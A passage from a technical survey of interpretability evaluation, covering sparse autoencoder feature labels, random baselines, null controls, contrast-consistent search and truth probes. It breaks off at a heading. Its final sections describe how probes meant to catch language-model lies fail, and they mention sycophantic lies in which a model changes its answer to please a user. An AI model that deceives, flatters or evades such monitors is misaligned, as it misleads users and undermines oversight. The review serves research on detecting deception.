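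Of 10,000 features sampled from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2, 2,061 were suitable for testing. Most had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether some generated passages had failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations, people compared passages with the feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

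So these features do miss text that people would expect them to respond to, although 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%. The true share could be higher, because the team left out rare features and those that stopped firing when the team shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample and probably favoured simple features. The team also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger. Feature absorption may partly explain this, since in a larger dictionary a feature for algebra can fire in place of a more general one for mathematics.

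A standard detection test would miss nearly all of this. The "harmful requests" feature could fail to activate on half of all harmful requests and still score well, because a random sample of text where the feature is inactive contains so few harmful requests.

### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The features came from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. They gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". On average, a reader who knows only the label is about as uncertain which feature it describes as if they had to choose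 among seven.

Some of the researchers' notes include details that the short labels left out. For example, different features labeled "plural nouns" fired mainly in algebra, in scientific text, or on nouns in prepositional phrases.

The 82.1% probably overstates how common this is. Most of the commonest labels in the collection are about singular and plural, so the features are far from a random sample of what a model represents. McCann also pools many layers of two models, and there is nothing wrong with calling a feature in each of two layers "plural nouns" if both respond to plural nouns. (The feature counts he gives for the two models add up to 747, and the one duplicate he mentions doesn't account for the difference from 722.)

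McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as bad, but he did not test any. His method counts only labels that match word for word. Language models often write long descriptions, which would rarely match exactly even if they meant the same thing.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure the problem directly. For each feature, you find the eight features that fire on the most similar text, then collect pairs of passages for each of these neighbours. One passage in each pair activates only the original feature, and the other activates only the neighbour. A language model reads the original feature's label and estimates how likely each passage is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the passage that does activate it. If the label fits both features equally well, the score will be about 0.5. With four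 pairs per neighbour, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real features.

He also suggests an easier correction, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems much too harsh, because a good "plural nouns" label with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009.

Comparing neighbouring features can also show that a feature, rather than its label, is at fault. In the case study for *DECODE*, experts diagnosed Gemma 2 features. One expert compared a feature that fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another that fired on "state". The first seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". A label that mentioned this exception could get a perfect discrimination score, but the expert classified the pair as a failure of the dictionary because the boundary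 between the two features is arbitrary.

### Agents that look for counterexamples

The person or model writing a label can create passages to test it instead of waiting for a revealing one to turn up. In the original project, OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its own label, measured how the neuron responded to them, and let GPT-4 revise the label, which raised the scores.

Later systems turn this into a loop. An agent (a language model that can run experiments and act on the results) proposes a label, writes text to test it, looks at the activations and tries again. SAGE does this for SAE features, and OpenMAIA is a related agent built on open models. For the "not" feature, an agent might start with the label "the word 'not'" and test it on "It is not raining". The feature does not activate, so the label is too broad and the agent narrows it to "'not' after 'did'". It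 then tries "They do not agree", which should not activate the feature if the new label is right. The feature activates, so this label is too narrow and the agent widens it. Wason's more successful students tested their guesses in much the same way.

Ma and colleagues built a method that revises a label step by step along a branching tree of alternatives. It writes each label as a list of components, so a feature with two meanings can have both in its description. They report that both the stepwise revision and the component lists improved the labels. A related study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to search for counterexamples to the claim that a feature represents reasoning. It also inserts individual tokens into text to test whether they are enough to activate the feature. This is a good check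 because SAE training can favour simple cues that merely accompany reasoning.

The usual scores may barely show the improvement. In a test with random inactive tokens, correcting the label from "not" to the exact phrases would raise its score only from 99.8% to 100%, although its precision would rise from 0.2 to 1. A fair evaluation of an agent therefore needs hard negatives that the agent did not write.

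An agent also gets evidence only from the sentences it tests. If its label is "references to coffee", it may test sentences about tea, cocoa and cafés but none containing "coffin", which starts with the same letters. Agents are especially likely to miss spelling patterns, because language models read tokens, not letters. When Huang's team audited test sentences written by GPT-3.5, most of the invalid ones were for labels about things like spelling.

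### Experts who see the machine's answer first

All of these methods leave the final judgement to a language model. *DECODE* describes software that involves people in the judging. Three language models each wrote a label for every one of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B, and the software grouped similar phrases to show where the models agreed. Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours judging labels and features.

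One of the three experts liked to read the agreed phrase before looking at the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and marked the label as inadequate. The expert later looked more closely, saw that the examples did express the idea in wordings such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. The study describes this as anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information one sees. The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first and showed no such effect. The evidence comes from only one person and three features, with no controlled comparison, but showing people the examples before the labels takes little effort.

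It is also a slightly odd case of anchoring, because the expert was too quick to reject the machine's answer. Accepting an answer too quickly seems at least as likely in general. If three models have read similar examples and agree on a label that is too broad, a reader who starts with that label will find that every example fits it.

The study also tested a fixed rule that classified features from their scores, without anyone looking at the features. The rule classified 58% of the "noisy" features, those with no coherent pattern in their examples, as well explained and only 10% as noisy. Individual experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of them. However, the rule accepted labels with an average score as low as 0.35, when chance is 0.5 on each test, so a stricter rule might have done better. The correct answers were also the judgement of one of the study's authors, with help from Claude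 Opus 4.8.

The experts could read only a small fraction of the features. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, and a simple classifier extended these to the rest. The experts' own judgements had an average F1 over five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference answers, while the extended ones scored only 0.23 to 0.29. At a little under a minute per label, one expert would need more than 200 hours to read all 16,384 features, and this is a small dictionary. *DECODE* recommends saving the experts' time for borderline features and having several people judge each of those.

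## Dictionaries and models with nothing to find

A label can predict a feature's activity very well even if the model has learned nothing worth labelling. Researchers check for this with a random baseline, which is a model or dictionary that is at least partly random. If the baseline's features get equally convincing labels, convincing labels are not evidence that the real model learned the concepts they name.

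### A language model that nobody trained

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions:

- In one version they redrew every weight at random, keeping only the mean and spread of each weight matrix.
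- In another they did the same but kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token.
- For the third they used the models as they were before any training.

None of the random versions predicts text well. The team had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted tokens.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest, which has 70 million. An earlier Anthropic study had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

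The team also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the labels for random models come from patterns already in the text. In a random model, "coffee" still starts as the same list of numbers every time. The random layers scramble that list in a fairly consistent way, so an SAE can find a direction for "coffee" and a language model can name it correctly.

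The features in trained and random models do differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, it stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, it spread out in later layers, as you would expect if those layers contain more abstract concepts. Fuzzing doesn't give more abstract features higher scores, because "the word 'coffee'" is at least as easy to score as a subtle idea. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

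### Artificial features with a known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They began with artificial activations, so that they would know the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. A perfect SAE would have recovered all 3,200 directions.

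When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAEs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

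An SAE can rebuild activations from the wrong features because different sets of features can add up to the same activations. Suppose the true feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8). When it is active with strength 5, it gives the activations (3, 4). A dictionary that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild these perfectly with strengths 3 and 4, although neither direction is the true feature. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are far more such alternatives.

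The artificial features switched on independently, unlike real concepts. TopK again recovered features best in a benchmark where they were correlated. But its advantage did not carry over to a real language model, so the exact recovery rates are weak evidence about real SAEs.

### Three partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so there the team used baselines. An SAE has two halves. The encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and the decoder holds the direction that each active feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. Normally both halves start out random and then learn. The team built three SAEs that could learn only in part:

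- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the encoder uses to detect features stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds above which features become active, and the decoder.

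The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already accounted for 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their initial directions.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Besides scoring labels, the team ran two standard tests. Sparse probing finds the one feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature alone can classify them, with guessing scoring 0.5. Causal editing copies selected feature values from one input to another. Copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the success rates for making the intended change and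 for leaving everything else alone.

The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the scores don't all come from the same baseline. These are the results for BatchTopK:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
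| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on causal editing is hardly a success, because an edit that changed nothing should score about 0.5 by leaving everything else alone. The team also repeated the tests with three random seeds, on another layer of Gemma and on a Llama model. The trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Match" therefore overstates how well the baselines did, although the gaps are still surprisingly small.

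### What a near-tie with a random baseline means

If a partly random dictionary does almost as well on a test as a trained one, passing the test isn't enough to show that the trained one has found the model's own features. What else the result shows depends on which part was random. A label describes what a feature responds to, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines have encoders that learn freely, so their good labels aren't very surprising. The soft-frozen SAE, for example, scored 0.88. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

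The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder almost certainly can't reach a given true feature exactly, since Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions starting within the permitted distance of that feature is less than 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>. But even a little freedom seems to matter, because when the limit was tightened from 0.8 to 0.95, the SAE still scored 0.68 on causal editing, well above the 0.55 of the fully frozen decoder.

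The labels may be correct even when there is a near-tie. One of the baselines' features was labeled "terms related to measurements and quantities". A random direction may well respond to such terms, because language models tend to give similar words similar activations. The label would then correctly describe what the feature responds to, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model has a separate feature for measurements.

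One defence of SAEs is that features may be meaningful in groups, even if single features are not. Korznikov's team reply that people label and steer features one at a time. They also repeated sparse probing with the best five features instead of one. The best baselines came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs.

Other SAE researchers have mostly accepted the results and blamed the scores. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered Heap's results valid, but partly a product of the auto-interpretation method. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead salmon because it had not corrected for the number of tests.) In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded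 that researchers should stop using two of its tests and that the rest are noisier than people had assumed. Korznikov's team also describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

### False discoveries among thousands of features

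Sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 features, so many that some will track almost any concept by chance. The same problem affects anyone who searches a dictionary for features related to a topic. Suppose 300 features in a dictionary of 32,768 really are related to sentiment, and we test every feature at the usual 5% significance level. If the test detects 80% of the real ones, we get 240 true discoveries. We also get about 1,623 false ones, which is 5% of the other 32,468. So 87% of our "sentiment features" would be unrelated to sentiment.

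A much stricter significance level would remove most of the false discoveries, but also many of the true ones. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of discoveries that are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE features with a method called knockoffs:

1. For each feature, create an artificial copy, its knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but their construction makes no use of the sentiment labels.
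2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all the real features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate *W*, the size of the weight that the classifier gives the real feature minus the size of the weight that it gives the knockoff.

A feature that adds nothing about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have *W* at or above *t*. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method picks the smallest *t* for which

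(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

and selects the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from an SAE for the smallest Pythia model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. The rule accepts that threshold only if at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or below, because it adds one to that count and 12 ÷ 129 is just under 0.1.

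Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or chance correlations. The claim about the 75% is too strong, because some of those 383 features may be related to sentiment too weakly for the test to detect, and a feature for commas could be real and still be useless for judging film reviews. Enkhbayar also describes features that scored far below their knockoffs as actively misleading, but the method treats such results as chance. The 10% is an average over many repetitions, not a guarantee about these 129 features. It also depends on the features roughly following a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero.

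Even a perfect version of this test would not show whether the model uses the features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with another method for controlling false discoveries and removed them one at a time. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature made almost no difference, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but a broader comparison gave similar results. Among removals that had some effect, predictions based on statistical association got the direction right in 17% to 35% of cases. Some of the misses are probably cases where the association implied no effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds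 to tiny changes in the activations, were right in 91% to 97%.

### Training the dictionary again

Another check is to train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start and see whether the feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Few features were close to this average, as many reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none.

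The unstable features, those that appeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, fired less often, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their automatic labels used the word "substring" more often (38.9% of labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features) and "phrase" less often (4.1%, compared with 32.0%). From a label alone, GPT-5 correctly identified whether a feature was stable or unstable 88% of the time.

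As a group, the unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they are not just noise. Suppose that part has three dimensions. One SAE might divide it into the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another into (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest similarity between directions from the two sets is 0.67, so no feature counts as having reappeared, although both sets span the same three dimensions. A label for one of these features may be accurate, but the feature belongs to only one of many possible ways to divide up the space.

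The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match among those learned from 500 million, as did 29% of the features learned from 50 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE trained on more data would learn the same features.

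Features that match only loosely can have unrelated labels. In one such pair, the label from the small-data SAE described medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other label described mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than".

Recurrence is a useful check on the dictionary, but it can't replace a comparison with a random model. If Heap's team had trained a second SAE on one of their random models, it would probably have found many of the same single-word features.

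### When every empty candidate fails the test

All of these checks depend on null controls, which are candidates the researchers know to be empty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why they are needed with an example from physics. A simplified model of a physical system should be able to predict its own future. A "model" that sets every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed such a test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

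The same team studied SAE features at two layers in each of two Pythia models. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. Their nulls were a random direction, a real feature with its numbers shuffled, a real feature with added noise, and a feature that almost never fired. All 16 nulls (four at each layer) failed, and they were easy to reject because their top tokens were never more than 1.2 times as common as usual.

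The team then removed real features that had passed the test and checked whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the labelled token. It did for 45% of the 405 features they could check this way, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore carried real information, but the ablation did not support most of them, even though the earlier test had rejected every null.

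The ablation may have missed some real effects. To check, the team removed directions that, by its calculations, should affect the labelled token. In the smaller model, the ablation detected 90% of these. In the larger model, it often gave the wrong result, 93% of the time at one layer, so the team could not confirm that it worked there.

An appendix describes how the analysis changed. On 1 September 2026 the team fixed a plan, which included a promise to withdraw the claim if the difference between real and control features might be zero. After seeing the first result, they made seven changes. For example, they began choosing each label on one set of text and testing it on another, redefined the label as the next token instead of the current one, and used three controls per feature instead of one. They also left out features whose token was too rare to test. The appendix gives enough detail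 to compare several versions of the result:

| Version of the analysis | Real features supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 46% | 7% |
| After the changes | 45% | 0.5% |
| After the changes, using only the first control | 45% | 2% |
| After the changes, counting untestable features as failures | 31% | not given |
| Strengthening features instead of removing them | 65% | no controls |
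| Counting success on either intervention | 70% | no controls |

The share of supported features was nearly the same in the first two rows, so the main claim doesn't depend on the changes. But real features went from doing about 7 times as well as controls to about 90 times. Some of the changes, such as testing a label on new text, are clear improvements. Still, a reader who saw only the final version would think the contrast was sharper than the team first found.

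The test also rejected every null only after a change. In the first run that followed the plan, it rejected 15 of 16 nulls and passed a noisy copy of a real feature at one layer.

Another experiment tested whether two models represent text in the same way. The standard test at first rejected every null. The team judged those nulls too weak and replaced them with harder ones, and the test then accepted 12 of 20. Harder nulls make a better test, but the team chose them knowing that the first set had produced no evidence for their argument.

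## A direction in language models that was taken for knowledge of the truth

Null controls can show by experiment that a test accepts the wrong candidates, but sometimes a few lines of algebra are enough to show it. In 2022, one team proposed a way to find knowledge in a language model even when the model's output is false, by looking for a direction in its activations that satisfies the logic of true and false. A year later, another team proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the same logic.

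A language model may repeat a popular misconception because it learned from human text, even if its activations contain the right answer. An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled as true or false, so it doesn't help when people don't know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

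### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the easiest difference to find would be which word comes last.
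4. Train a probe that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Call it *p*(yes) for the "Yes" text and *p*(no) for the "No" text.

Training minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the confidence loss pushes one probability towards 0. If *p*(yes) is 0.9 and *p*(no) is 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. To answer the question, we average *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true", so the team tried each end as "true" and counted the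 more accurate result.

They tested six models on ten sets of two-choice questions, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five of the models (the sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets). The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

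It was natural to conclude that CCS had found what the models knew. It was trained without correct answers, and a probe trained on one task often worked on unrelated ones. Misleading prompts also seemed not to reduce its accuracy. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers mostly had little effect on the other models, so this comparison depends on one model. Most importantly, Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a model would satisfy the same consistency conditions.

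### Why the losses do not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this last argument is wrong. Compare a perfect truth probe with a probe that answers "yes" to every question about cats and "no" to everything else:

| Question | Truth probe: *p*(yes), *p*(no) | Cat probe: *p*(yes), *p*(no) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
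| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each pair of numbers adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both losses are zero for both probes. The cat probe gets half the questions wrong, but CCS scores both probes equally.

In general, a probe can reach zero loss by following any rule *h* that gives each question a 1 or a 0. Suppose *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe's answer to each question is *h*.

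A second proof covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected confidence loss, the square of the smallest of *p*(yes), *p*(no), 1 − *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), so it treats "yes" and "no" alike. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Changing them to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the total at 0.02. Any number of answers can be reversed this way without changing the loss.

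The proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that CCS will find them. CCS can only use a direction that is already in the activations. A direction that responds only to cats would give *p*(yes) = *p*(no) = 1 for a text about cats, and so a consistency loss of 1. The cat probe instead needs a direction that responds to cats followed by "Yes" and to other subjects followed by "No". It wasn't obvious that real models contain directions like that, or that CCS training would lead to one of them rather than to truth.

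### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar's team gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model, to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had done well on the original prompts, but with the added words its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The team trained the CCS probe 50 times from different random starts, and in a substantial number of runs it predicted with 100% accuracy which word ended the prompt. Two standard methods, one that finds the main direction in the activations and one that finds the main clusters, also detected the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

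In a more realistic version, the team added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A model tuned to follow instructions was less affected at first, but gave similar results when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, but it did not include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answers, as did CCS on the instruction-tuned model.

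The activations still contained the correct answers, since a probe trained with labels worked well in every experiment, but CCS had found something more prominent. CCS also agreed more often than chance would explain with the standard methods, which don't use consistency. Most of its original success therefore probably came from comparing paired texts, and little from the losses.

These distractions are stronger than any in an ordinary dataset. Farquhar and colleagues also counted all 50 runs, while Burns's team kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. Selecting by loss might have removed some of the bad probes, although the proofs give no reason to expect it. "Alice's opinion" may also be the wrong label. According to a footnote in the paper, the direction may simply register whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is".

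The problem extends far beyond CCS, because a criterion that many features meet can't pick out the one you named. Consistency is such a criterion, since truth has to be consistent and so do the opinions of Alice, a political party or an astrologer. Burns has suggested that a model will have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could examine each one. Farquhar's team doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many groups. To distinguish truth from these other features, researchers need cases where the features would give different answers.

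### Negated statements and other new formats

Labelled examples provide some of those cases. But anything that correlates with truth throughout the training data remains a possible explanation, just as the meaning of BERT's neuron 221 seemed to depend on the collection of text examined.

Negation is the simplest example. A probe trained only on statements without negation, such as "The city of Paris is in France", could get a perfect score by detecting whether the city and country match. It would then be wrong about every statement like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true even though the city and country don't match. Something similar happens in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers on statements without negation. From layer 4, the probes were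 almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

Even those probes did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on lists of two cities didn't help. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also turned the best direction almost at right angles to the old one.

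*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the kind of probe. It tested this by training probes on plain statements and testing them on negated ones about the same facts, in models of increasing ability. A more direct remedy is to include negations in the training data. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction to statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, and used it unchanged in 15 fine-tuned models. On 200 held-out statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with false positives limited to 1%, it typically caught only half of the positives.

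A probe's high score can also come partly from the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares probes with a floor, the score obtainable from simple properties of the input without the model. If a probe scores no higher than the floor, its score is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond those properties.

Wording also affects how well a model itself separates true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French and Spanish. In all ten models they tested, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like the model's training data. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a failure of probes to transfer from the original wording can't explain the result.

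*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and each probe worked well on the other four. All of them did badly on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them, so one direction can separate true from false across these cases. However, this probe was tested on new examples of the same kinds it was trained on, and Ying and colleagues warn that it could miss a new kind of deception.

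The model also shows little sign of using this general direction. Steering a smaller Llama model along it made correct answers to factual questions slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along most of the narrower directions made them slightly more likely.

### Probes for lies and deception

A lie detector has to distinguish lies from other false statements. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on harmless falsehoods. In one test, the model played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In another, it was an actor reciting the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". A third tested sarcasm. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses in these tests as deceptive, but fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. "Intent to deceive" is therefore not a fair label for what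 these probes detect, though "false or invented statements" might be a fair label for some of it.

A probe's success on new topics can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes trained to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. These probes still separated the two kinds of instruction when the response made no claim that could be a lie.

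In the most thorough test so far, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given while the model played a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They put true and false answers after the same character description, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the character. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed under these conditions.

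To see what the probes were tracking, the team built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Obedience:** the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]", so a probe that tracks obedience prefers the false one.
- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to give another.
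- **A character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes something false.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these three tests, but a new probe passed them all. Its training data included true answers that break an instruction and false answers that follow it, cases for which the rival explanations predict different results. However, the team designed the new probe after learning how the others failed, so it might still fail for a reason nobody has tested.

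As of late 2026, truth probes work well on simple facts, including negated ones with the right training data or layer, but no probe has proved reliable across all kinds of deception. Some researchers have stopped looking for one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception an organisation is worried about. Others are still trying to remove the rival explanations from the training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that a probe can learn nothing useful from the answer alone.

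### Attention heads said to measure bias

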